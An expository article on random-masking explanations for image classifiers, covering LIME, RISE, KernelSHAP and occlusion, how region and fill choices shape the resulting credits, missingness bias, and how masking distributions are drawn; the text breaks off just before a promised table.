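# Explaining image classifiers with random masks and sparse surrogates

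## What a random-masking explanation is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a number for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "tennis ball". A random-masking explanation estimates how much each part of one picture contributed to one of those numbers. To produce it, the user covers random parts of the picture, runs the classifier on the result, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The user then fits a simple formula that predicts that number based on which parts were visible. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and software usually displays them as a coloured map over the picture.

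The technique belongs to explainable AI, the part of machine learning that studies why a model gives the outputs it gives.

### The classifier's score

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard image classifier, a neural network that passes a colour image through a series of layers and outputs a probability for each class. Just before producing the probabilities, the network computes a raw value for each class, the *logit*, which can be any positive or negative number. An explanation concerns one class at a time. The user picks the class and chooses either its probability or its logit as the *score*, written f.

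The probability and the logit are not interchangeable. The probabilities of all the classes must add up to one, so the probability of "dog" can fall just because the evidence for "cat" has grown. Near 0 or 1, the probability also hardly changes even when the logit changes a lot. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, uses the probability as the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit.

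One picture can therefore have several explanations. For one photograph in the LIME paper, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. Ribeiro and colleagues explained each class separately. The map for "electric guitar" picked out the fretboard, which helped explain why the network favored that class even though the guitar was acoustic.

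Other explanation methods use the network's internals, such as its gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko point out in *RISE* (2018) that such methods need access to those internals and that many of them work only with certain architectures. Masking only requires submitting images and reading scores, so it works on a model behind a paid service, and a user can apply the same procedure to two models whose internals have nothing in common. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) says this approach treats attribution as "an input-output experiment".

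Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The planted flaw was a large one, so the result doesn't show how well people would spot a subtle one.

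### The procedure

The steps below follow the description of LIME for images in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), generalized slightly to cover related methods.

1. Divide the image into d *regions*. A region is whatever the user hides or shows as a whole: a single pixel, a square patch, or a superpixel, which is a patch of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Draw masks. A *mask* is a list z of d zeros and ones, one per region, where 1 means visible and 0 means hidden. The *masking distribution* is the probability rule that generates the masks. A fair coin toss for each region is the simplest.
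3. Fill the hidden regions. A classifier accepts only complete images, so something has to stand in for the missing pixels. That content is the *fill*: black, a mean colour, a blur or generated content. A pixel in region j gets the value zⱼ × (original) + (1 − zⱼ) × (fill).
4. Query the classifier. Run it on every filled image and record the score.
5. Fit a *surrogate*, a simple model that predicts the score from the mask. It is usually linear: g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … , with one coefficient per region. Least squares chooses the coefficients that make the squared gaps between g(z) and the recorded scores as small as possible.
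6. Display the coefficients. The coefficient bⱼ is the *credit* of region j. A positive credit means that showing the region tends to raise the score, and a negative one that it tends to lower it.

The default version of LIME that Garreau and Mardaoui analyse uses roughly 100 superpixels and 1,000 masks, fills hidden superpixels with their mean colour, and normally shows the user the five regions with the largest positive credit. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) still use this recipe in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, where they explain images of ordinary size with a grid of 256 square patches and 1,023 random masks. Their surrogate is *sparse*, meaning that the fitting rule favours formulas with few non-zero coefficients. Sparsity can give many patches the same credit, often zero, which leaves them unranked relative to each other. To rank those patches, Danese and colleagues add a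 second, smaller term from the same masks, which is the mean probability with a patch visible minus the mean with it hidden.

### Four regions and sixteen masks

Suppose a photograph splits into four quarters, which show a dog's head, its body, some grass and a ball. The score is the probability of "dog", and suppose it happens to follow this rule exactly:

f(z) = 0.1 + 0.5 × head + 0.2 × body + 0 × grass − 0.1 × ball

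Each name stands for 1 if that quarter is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The user does not know the rule and can only run the classifier. Four regions allow 2⁴ = 16 masks, and these are the 16 scores:

| Visible | neither grass nor ball | grass only | ball only | grass and ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither head nor body | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| body only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| head only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
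| head and body | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

When every mask appears exactly once, whether one quarter is visible is uncorrelated with whether another is, so a region's least-squares coefficient is the mean score with the region visible minus the mean score with it hidden. The eight scores with the head visible, in the bottom two rows, average 0.65, and the eight with it hidden average 0.15, so the head's coefficient is 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.2 for the body, 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 for the grass and 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.1 for the ball, so the surrogate recovers the rule.

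Real images have too many possible masks for this. One picture that Garreau and Mardaoui use as an illustration has 72 superpixels, which makes about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible masks. The user has to draw a sample, and the coefficients vary from one sample to the next. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that as the number of sampled masks grows, LIME's coefficients converge to a fixed limit, for which they give a formula. That limit is the *estimand*. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define the term more generally as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly.

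LIME normally gives more weight to masks that hide less of the image. If all masks count equally, the formula reduces to twice the difference between the mean score with the region visible and the mean score overall. For the dog's head, that is 2 × (0.65 − 0.40) = 0.5, as before. Using more masks brings the coefficients closer to the estimand but does not change the estimand.

### From one grey square to random masks

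The oldest method in this family hides one part of the image at a time. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the square hid the face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest response in the network's fifth layer was to the lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so looking only at that internal response would have identified the wrong part.

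This method is called occlusion, and each of its masks contains a single zero. A region's credit is the score of the full image minus the score with that region hidden. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) uses the same formula. For the dog's head, the credit is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Occlusion gets all four credits right with five queries instead of 16, because under an additive rule a region's effect doesn't depend on which other regions are visible.

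Many scores are not additive. Suppose a photograph shows two zebras, A and B, and the classifier gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 if both are hidden. Hiding either zebra alone leaves the score at 0.9, so occlusion gives each a credit of zero, although together they account for the whole prediction.

Across all four masks, the mean score is 0.9 with A visible and (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 with A hidden. A therefore gets a credit of 0.4, and the same calculation gives B 0.4 too. The surrogate is 0.3 + 0.4A + 0.4B. It describes the classifier poorly, since it is off by 0.2 on every mask and predicts a "probability" of 1.1 for the full image, but it does find both animals. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) sets up the same situation as a test. The researchers optimise two image features until either one alone gives the same output as both together, and they expect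 a sound explanation to credit the two equally.

Such redundancy is fairly common in photographs. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into 49 patches. They searched for minimal sets of patches that on their own kept at least 90 per cent of the classifier's confidence. Their widest search found two such sets with no patch in common in 15 per cent of the images, and three or four in another 3 per cent. When any two sets were allowed to share one patch, 31 per cent of the images had two to five sets. These are probably undercounts, since the search does not try every combination. If an image has two entirely separate sets, hiding any one patch leaves at least one set whole, so occlusion may well show very little effect.

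Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem in text classification. They trained classifiers that used at most ten known words per review, and checked how many of those words each explanation method recovered. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because changing a single word often has no effect on a tree's prediction. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the words for both types of classifier.

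LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides many regions in the same image and fits a sparse linear surrogate to the scores. A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) kept the linear formula and changed the weights. Its method, KernelSHAP, weights the masks so that the regression yields Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a payout among players. The Shapley value of a region is the average change in score when the region joins a set of visible regions, taken over all such sets with prescribed weights. The credits add up to the difference between the scores of the full image and the fully hidden one. In the dog example, 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.6, which equals 0.7 − 0.1. The paper also showed that LIME's rule-of-thumb weights do not in general give Shapley values.

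RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) also hides many places at once but fits no regression. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the average score over the masks that leave it visible, and estimate it by adding up the masks, each weighted by its score. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. Applied to the 16 scores above, this rule gives 0.65 for the head, 0.50 for the body, 0.40 for the grass and 0.35 for the ball. The order matches the regression, but the grass gets 0.40 even though it has no effect on the score. RISE values are therefore good for ranking regions, but a value of zero has no special meaning.

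Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE all compare scores across partly hidden copies of one image. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places them in a family of 26 methods that differ in how they remove parts of the input, which output they study and how they summarise the effect. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) writes LIME and KernelSHAP, the two that use regression, as the same linear problem and attributes the differences between them to how they sample masks and which fitting rule they use.

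### What the user has to choose

Anyone who runs the procedure must choose regions, a fill, a masking distribution and a surrogate. These choices affect the estimand, not only speed or noise.

If one region covers the whole dog, the explanation cannot separate the head from the body, however many masks are used. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) recounts earlier work showing that, even with a single grey square, changing the square's size can move the focus of the map. Garreau and Mardaoui note that a region can get almost no credit, however important it is, if the fill looks much like what it replaces. The credit of 0.4 for each zebra came entirely from masks that hid the other zebra, so a masking distribution that seldom hid either would have produced a smaller number from the same classifier and photograph. A linear surrogate cannot express "either one is enough",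 so it splits the credit between the zebras and does not match the classifier's output exactly.

Sarpong and Commey write, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." The credit of 0.5 for the dog's head, for example, depends not only on the classifier and the photograph but also on the division into four quarters, the choice of fill, the 16 equally weighted masks and the straight-line fit.

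## Choosing the regions to hide and what replaces them

The regions determine how many coefficients the surrogate has and how finely it can divide credit for the classifier's output across the image. The fill that replaces a hidden region defines what it means for that region to be absent. Choosing the regions and the fill separately is risky, because a grid of small patches that works well with one fill can make the classifier's output meaningless with another.

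### Pixels, patches and superpixels

Many classifiers take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. For a picture of that size, the usual kinds of region compare as follows.

| Region | Number of regions, d | Fewest masks for least squares | Finest detail it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 50,176 | 50,177 | one pixel |
| 16 × 16 patch | 196 | 197 | a small square, whatever it contains |
| Superpixel | roughly 50 to 150 | 51 to 151 | an area of similar colour |

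Ordinary least squares must find d coefficients and the constant b₀, so it has no unique solution with fewer than d + 1 masks. LIME's default of 1,000 masks is more than enough for 100 superpixels, but for single pixels it leaves about fifty unknowns per recorded score. Only a fitting rule that assumes most coefficients are zero can work with so few masks. Garreau and Mardaoui prove a guarantee that requires a number of masks growing with the seventh power of d, so doubling the number of regions multiplies the requirement by 128. This is a worst-case figure, and in their experiments on handwritten digits, the results with 1,000 masks already matched the theory closely.

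Using smaller regions also reduces the credit each one gets. Garreau and Mardaoui study a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel and the fill is black, that superpixel gets a credit of 1. If the shape crosses p superpixels, the detector outputs 1 only when all p are visible, and each gets about 1/2^(p−1). That is 0.5 each for two superpixels, 0.06 for five, and 0.00003 for 16, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 1,000 masks. A superpixel containing a sliver of the shape gets as much credit as one containing nearly all of it. These figures assume that each region is visible half the time and that all masks count equally.

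Patches are the same for every picture, which makes explanations easy to compare, but one patch may contain both a dog's ear and the wall behind it. Superpixels follow visible edges, but their boundaries depend on the algorithm. LIME's default, quickshift, groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared quickshift with three other algorithms on biological images and found that the parts LIME selected varied strongly with the algorithm. Compact-Watershed agreed best with a human reference and quickshift agreed least, although a human reference does not establish which areas the classifier used. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in the picture can also change which areas LIME marks, because it makes superpixels very uneven in size. The paper proposes letting the user draw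 the regions by hand.

### Hidden content that remains inferable

Neighbouring pixels are usually almost the same, so hiding isolated pixels removes little information. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) kept a random 10 per cent of the pixels in each of 100 photographs and estimated the rest from their neighbours. One network still gave the correct class an average probability of 52 per cent, and another gave it 44 per cent. When the 10 per cent kept formed a single box in the centre, the figures fell to 14 and 17 per cent. A lone pixel therefore tends to get almost no credit, just as occlusion gave each zebra none, because other parts of the picture carry the same information.

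Masking a whole object along its exact outline leaves a silhouette, so a blacked-out bicycle still has the shape of a bicycle. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) compares this precise masking with two other ways of hiding objects from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. Covering the object's bounding box removes the silhouette but may also cover parts of neighbouring objects. Goldshmidt's own compromise covers the box but leaves the neighbouring objects inside it visible.

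For each test picture, GPT-4o wrote a question about one object and named that object. PixelSHAP then gave every object a Shapley value based on how much the model's answer changed. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the named object received the most credit.

| Model | Exact outline | Bounding box | Box sparing neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6 | 58.1 | 67.5 |
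| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 49.3 | 43.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 49.8 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Always choosing the most central object scored 37.5. The compromise was not best on every measure, since for Llama the plain box placed the named object among the top two in 75 per cent of pictures, against 70 per cent for the compromise. The test relies on GPT-4o's judgement of which object a question requires, and a model may have used something else. Silhouettes can reveal the class to image classifiers too, which complicates the tests of credited pixels described later.

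### What "absent" means under each fill

When each region is visible half the time and all masks count equally, LIME's limit formula credits a region with the mean score when it is visible minus the mean score when it is hidden. If the fill looks just like the content it replaces, the two means are equal and the credit is zero, even if the classifier relies heavily on those pixels.

The effect of the fill value is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Here, Garreau and Mardaoui show that a region's credit is the sum, over its pixels, of weight × (original value − fill value). If a region has 100 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 and a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), its credit is 0.8 with a black fill and −0.2 with a white fill.

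| Fill | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 100 × 0.01 × (0.8 − 0) | 0.8 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 100 × 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.5) | 0.3 |
| Mean of the region (0.8) | 100 × 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.8) | 0 |
| White (1) | 100 × 0.01 × (0.8 − 1) | −0.2 |

The classifier and the picture never change, yet the region goes from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Hidden regions can be filled with a **constant colour**. Black is a popular choice, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, find no clear reason to treat it as neutral. They ran LIME on 10,000 photographs with eight fill colours and compared the highest-credited patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the explanations from two colours agreed only slightly more than random explanations would.

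An absent region can be filled with its **mean colour**, which removes texture and internal edges but keeps the average colour. Clear sky or a plain white coat hardly changes, so it gets little credit even if the classifier depends on it. LIME uses this fill by default, but it combines awkwardly with superpixels because the more uniform a superpixel is, the less the fill changes it.

Blurring a region treats "absent" as "out of focus". A blur is a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail but keeps broad areas of light and colour that the classifier can still use. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) blurred 2,000 entire photographs, and the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among 1,000 classes. A region that matters for its colour or rough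 shape can therefore get too little credit.

Trędowicz and colleagues' method, SEAMS, shows how much an explanation can depend on this residue. It searches for one small set of pixels that preserves the network's output, rather than drawing random masks. During the search, it replaces everything else with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a distorted copy of the same picture. The researchers then tested the finished masks on ten pictures. The class probability averaged 0.93 with a blurred fill and 0.68 with a grey one. Changing the fill from blurred to grey lowered the probability from 0.93 to 0.34 for a spaniel and from 1.00 to 0.26 for a coucal, a kind of bird, while a carousel stayed at 0.97. The researchers regard the grey figures as conservative lower bounds because the search never used that fill. For the spaniel and the coucal, though, the selected pixels were enough only with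 a blurred background.

**Content from other images.** A hidden region can be filled with whatever another photograph has in the same place. Averaging over many donor photographs avoids dependence on any one of them, but each donor adds evidence for its own class and usually leaves a visible seam. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) pasted small sets of pixels, each enough on its own for the classifier to assign a class, onto photographs of other classes. Under their strictest setting, only about 20 per cent of the resulting images kept the class of the pasted pixels, even with their own method. Plain backgrounds were easier to override because the classifier gives all classes nearly equal probabilities on them.

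With **generated infill**, a region is absent when a second neural network, an inpainter, has replaced it with plausible content based on the visible part of the picture. The region then gets credit to the extent that the classifier responds differently to its actual content than to the infill.

### Masked pictures as unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on whole photographs treats a black square as part of the picture, with its own colour and sharp edges, because it has no way to ignore the square. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.39, whereas greying out scattered superpixels in the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that the background matters more than the car.

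Jain and colleagues measured this effect, which they call missingness bias, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. One model they tested was ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the picture. Its predictions on intact photographs were spread roughly evenly over the classes. When a random half of the patches were black, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with only a quarter of the patches black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original class. Predictions also changed quickly when they blacked out the least prominent patches first, so the loss of important content can't be the main cause.

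Other colours gave much the same result. Blurring or using very large patches reduced the bias but did not remove it. Superpixels also showed the bias.

The bias affects the surrogate directly, because the surrogate is fitted to the classifier's scores on masked pictures. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 masked pictures from LIME runs on 200 photographs, and the classifier's top prediction for about 20 per cent of these pictures was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). If nearly every masked picture scores close to zero for the class under study, the scores contain almost no information about individual regions. The regression then fits noise, and a new set of masks produces a different map.

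When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches blacked out, masking changed its predictions much less often. However, the explanation then describes the retrained network, not the original. Some networks already have this protection because their ordinary training includes pictures with grey rectangles. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a ResNet-50 trained this way lost far less accuracy under masking. Results from one network may therefore not carry over to another with the same architecture but different training.

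### Leaving the region out of the computation

Some networks don't need a fill. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and converts each one into a *token*, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers process the tokens as a set of any size, so the user can delete the tokens of hidden patches, and the network then receives nothing from those patches.

Jain and colleagues tested token deletion on ViT-S, a vision transformer about the size of ResNet-50. Even with half the patches gone, its predictions stayed evenly spread over the classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Blacking out patches also harmed ViT-S less than ResNet-50, so the architecture accounts for part of the gain, but deleting tokens harmed it even less. Token deletion also made LIME's output more informative. Removing the patches LIME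 ranked highest changed ViT-S's predictions faster than removing random ones, whereas for ResNet-50 the two had about the same effect. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) adopts token deletion for the same reason, and shows masked images that vision transformers classify correctly and ResNet-50 does not.

Token deletion removes whole patches, so when a superpixel covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues delete the entire token. This hides slightly more of the image than the mask specifies.

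CNNs need a complete grid of values at every layer, so they require more elaborate surgery. Balasubramanian and Feizi's *layer masking* carries the mask through the network alongside the picture:

1. Before each filter, it fills a narrow strip inside the hidden area with averages of the adjacent visible values, so that the filter does not respond to an artificial edge.
2. After each filter, it updates the mask. An output counts as visible if any of its inputs was visible.
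3. At the final averaging step, it divides by the visible share of the grid, so that a half-hidden picture does not produce half-strength signals.

In one experiment, randomly chosen regions of ImageNet photographs were hidden until each photograph was completely covered, and ResNet-50's accuracy was averaged over the whole process. SLIC is a superpixel algorithm.

| Fill | 16 × 16 patches | SLIC superpixels | Quickshift superpixels |
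|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.347 | 0.395 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.542 | 0.551 |

Patches are by far the worst choice of region when the replacement is black or grey, but slightly the best with layer masking. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute the poor results to scattered black squares looking like a maze or crossword. Blacking out patches at random even did more damage (0.181) than blacking out the most important ones first (0.340), because the important patches tend to form one connected area. Layer masking also moved LIME's credit towards the main object. On 512 photographs divided into patches, the similarity between the credits and the object's outline rose from 0.02 with black and 0.08 with grey to 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. This is an improvement only if the classifier relies on the object.

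Chanchal and colleagues criticise layer masking because it can alter the network's output even when nothing is hidden. Their alternative, *activation-deactivation*, takes the values that derive from hidden pixels and sets them to zero at chosen points in the network. They prove that the modified network gives exactly the original output when every pixel is visible.

They tested the CNN version, ConvAD, on three networks and 150 photographs from each of three datasets. For each photograph, they ranked the pixels with LIME and two other methods and extracted a minimal set of pixels that kept the predicted class. They then pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network still predicted that class. ConvAD's sets did better than those of the other masking methods by 30 to 40 per cent on average. No single fill colour was best across networks and datasets. Sets found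 with different fills had overlap scores of 0.56 to 0.78, where 1 means identical, but they overlapped with the sets from ConvAD, which uses no fill, by only 0.2 to 0.47. This suggests that agreement between two fill colours is weak evidence that either is right.

ConvAD is less suited to finely scattered masks because most filter positions then cover both hidden and visible pixels, which leaves no clear way to decide which internal values to switch off. The experiment also concerned minimal sets of pixels, so it does not show how much the coefficients of a linear surrogate would improve. Token deletion, layer masking and activation-deactivation all require access to the network's internals, so someone who can only query a model through a paid service still has to choose a fill for the hidden pixels.

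### Filling the gap with plausible content

Agarwal and Nguyen instead tried to make masked pictures look like ordinary photographs, using DeepFill-v1, an inpainter trained on the same collection of pictures as the classifier. They replaced the bird in 1,000 photographs with different fills and ran a classifier that recognised 92.3 per cent of the originals. It still recognised 26.4 per cent after blurring, 13.3 per cent with grey, 8.9 per cent with generated content and 4.4 per cent with random noise. Noise removed the most evidence but looks nothing like a photograph, so a low recognition rate alone doesn't show that a fill is good.

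Generated content also reduced false alarms from hidden background. Filling a square outside the box around the object with grey changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while filling it with generated content changed it by 0.04. In LIME, replacing grey with generated content removed the concentration of "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze" predictions and made the maps more consistent when the researchers redrew the masks, although ordinary LIME was more consistent for birds and medium-sized objects. It also slightly reduced LIME's error rate in locating objects, from 28.1 to 26.6 per cent.

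Simple statistics of natural images can also be used to fill in the hidden pixels. A probability distribution fitted to patches of many photographs can generate the hidden patch, given the surrounding pixels. Another method, ROAD, needs less computation. It estimates each hidden pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. Trędowicz and colleagues used ROAD to check tests with a constant fill, and found that switching to it changed which method scored best. They removed pixels from least to most important according to each method and averaged the class probability that remained. On one vision transformer with a mean-colour fill, SEAMS scored 68 and integrated gradients scored 54. With ROAD, integrated gradients scored 83 and SEAMS scored 80.

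Critics of generated infill argue that the resulting explanations reflect the inpainter as well as the classifier. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog with its snout hidden, where the inpainter may draw another snout. The classifier's score then barely changes, so the snout gets almost no credit, even if the classifier relies on nothing else. This is the same problem as with the limit formula, this time with a fill that resembles the content. Chanchal and colleagues add that the inpainter is itself a black box. In Agarwal and Nguyen's own results, DeepFill-v1 produced backgrounds containing stray feathers and beaks when only the bird was left visible. Random masks that hide half the picture or more may well cause similar errors, because they often leave the inpainter with little to work from.

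One defence of inpainting is that every fill adds something to the picture. Grey squares add a crossword-like pattern that is no more related to the original scene than an invented background is. Users can also test an inpainter's influence by repeating the explanation with a different one. Agarwal and Nguyen tried a newer model, DeepFill-v2, and their results did not change significantly, but this is a weak test because the two models are versions of the same design.

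The snout example is harder to answer because a better inpainter would redraw the snout more convincingly. Low credit then correctly indicates that the snout gives the classifier little information beyond what the rest of the dog provides, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses the snout's pixels. Testing that requires a fill that removes the snout, or a network that can run without that region.

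## Drawing masks from independent and hierarchical distributions

Once the user has fixed the regions and the fill, the masking distribution determines which partly hidden pictures the classifier receives. Three quantities describe such a rule fairly well:

- The visibility rate is the probability that a given region is visible.
- The spread is the standard deviation of K, the number of visible regions in a mask.
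- The correlation between two regions is 0 if the state of one carries no information about the state of the other, and 1 if they always appear and disappear together.

The correlation is between regions inside one mask. Each new mask is still independent of the earlier ones.

### Independent draws

LIME tosses a fair coin for each region, which Garreau and Mardaoui write as d independent draws with probability 1/2. The general version draws a uniform random number between 0 and 1 for each region and makes the region visible if the number is below p. The visibility rate is then p and the correlation is zero. K follows a binomial distribution with mean dp and standard deviation √(dp(1 − p)).

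The standard deviation grows only with the square root of d, so the visible *share* of the picture varies less and less as the regions get smaller. With p = 1/2:

| Regions, d | Mean visible | Standard deviation | Share visible in about 95% of masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2.2 | 28–72% |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 40–60% |
| 196 | 98 | 7 | 43–57% |
| 50,176 | 25,088 | 112 | 49.6–50.4% |

With 100 superpixels, the chance that a run of 1,000 masks contains any with fewer than 30 or more than 70 visible regions is only about one in thirty. The chance that a given mask shows 90 or more is about 10⁻¹⁷. For large d, then, almost all the pictures given to the classifier are about half hidden. The exception in LIME's released code is the first mask, which is always all ones, so every sample includes the intact picture.

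Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured how far LIME's masked pictures lie from the originals on ImageNet. They treated each picture as a vector of pixel values and found a distance of about 0.7 times the original's Euclidean norm. That is close to √½, the ratio that results from zeroing pixels that hold half of the picture's total squared brightness.

Changing p shifts the range of how many regions are visible but doesn't widen it. With 100 regions and p = 0.9, nearly all masks show between 84 and 96 regions, so the sample no longer includes half-hidden pictures. To get both lightly and heavily hidden pictures in one sample, the user has to vary a setting from mask to mask, as a hierarchical masking distribution does.

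### Drawing the visibility rate first

One way to build a hierarchical distribution is to draw a new visibility rate for every mask:

1. Draw a rate P from a Beta(a, b) distribution.
2. Make each region visible with probability P, independently of the others.

Beta(a, b) is a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate is equally likely. Larger values of a and b concentrate the rate around a/(a + b), and values below 1 push it towards 0 or 1.

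The regions are independent only when P is known. If one region is visible, the mask probably has a high rate, which makes it more likely that another region is visible too. To calculate the size of this effect, let μ = a/(a + b) be the mean rate.

- A region is visible with probability μ, so its variance is μ(1 − μ).
- Given P, two regions are both visible with probability P². Over all masks, that probability is the mean of P².
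- The covariance of the two regions is the mean of P² minus μ², which is the variance of P. For a Beta distribution, this equals μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1).
- Dividing the covariance by the variance of one region gives the correlation, **1/(a + b + 1)**.

A uniform rate has a = b = 1, so the correlation is 1/3. A region is visible in half of all masks, but in two thirds of the masks that show another given region. The correlation is the same for neighbouring regions as for regions in opposite corners, because the shared rate doesn't depend on position. The correlation also doesn't depend on d.

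The spread follows from the correlation. The variance of K is the sum of d variances and d(d − 1) covariances, which comes to dμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (d − 1) × correlation]. For 100 regions:

| Rate drawn from | Visibility rate | Correlation | Standard deviation of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 7.0 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.5 | 0.09 | 15.8 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.5 | 0.33 | 29.2 |
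| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 35.5 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.8 | 0.09 | 12.6 |

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 5 to 7 because it applies to all 4,950 pairs of regions. The first five rows have the same visibility rate, so if a paper reports only "p = 0.5", readers can't tell which of these quite different samples it used.

The difference between mean scores, which gave the coefficients for the dog photograph, is a valid shortcut only when the regions are uncorrelated. When the rate is random, masks that show the grass also tend to show the head, so the grass would get a positive mean difference even though it has no effect. A regression on all regions together corrects for this in the dog example, where the score is additive.

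### Drawing the number of visible regions first

The user can also control the spread directly:

1. Draw a size k from a chosen list of probabilities for 0, 1, …, d.
2. Shuffle the regions and make the first k visible.

Any rule that treats all regions alike is equivalent to drawing the number of visible regions, k, and then choosing a random subset of that size. For LIME's coin tosses, k follows a binomial distribution. If the rate P is drawn uniformly, k is also uniform. The probability of exactly k visible regions is then C(d, k) × ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ᵈ⁻ᵏ dp, where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of size k. The integral equals k!(d − k)!/(d + 1)!, so the product is 1/(d + 1) for every k.

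The visibility rate q is the mean size divided by d. Solving the variance formula above for the correlation gives

correlation = [Var(K)/(d q(1 − q)) − 1] / (d − 1).

If every mask shows the same number of regions, Var(K) is zero and the correlation is −1/(d − 1). It is negative because showing one region leaves fewer visible places for the others. The correlation is −1/3 with four quarters and exactly two visible, but only about −0.01 with 100 regions.

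KernelSHAP has an unusual size distribution. As Tan and colleagues write it, the method gives a mask with k visible regions the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)].

There are C(d, k) masks of size k, so their total weight is (d − 1)/(k(d − k)). This weighting is therefore equivalent to choosing a size k with probability proportional to 1/(k(d − k)), then choosing a subset of that size at random. The formula divides by zero at k = 0 and k = d, so KernelSHAP instead requires the surrogate to match the classifier's scores exactly on the blank and intact pictures.

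For four regions, the three rules give these probabilities:

| Visible regions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% |
| Uniform rate or size | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| KernelSHAP | – | 36% | 27% | 36% | – |

The differences are modest here and become extreme with 100 regions:

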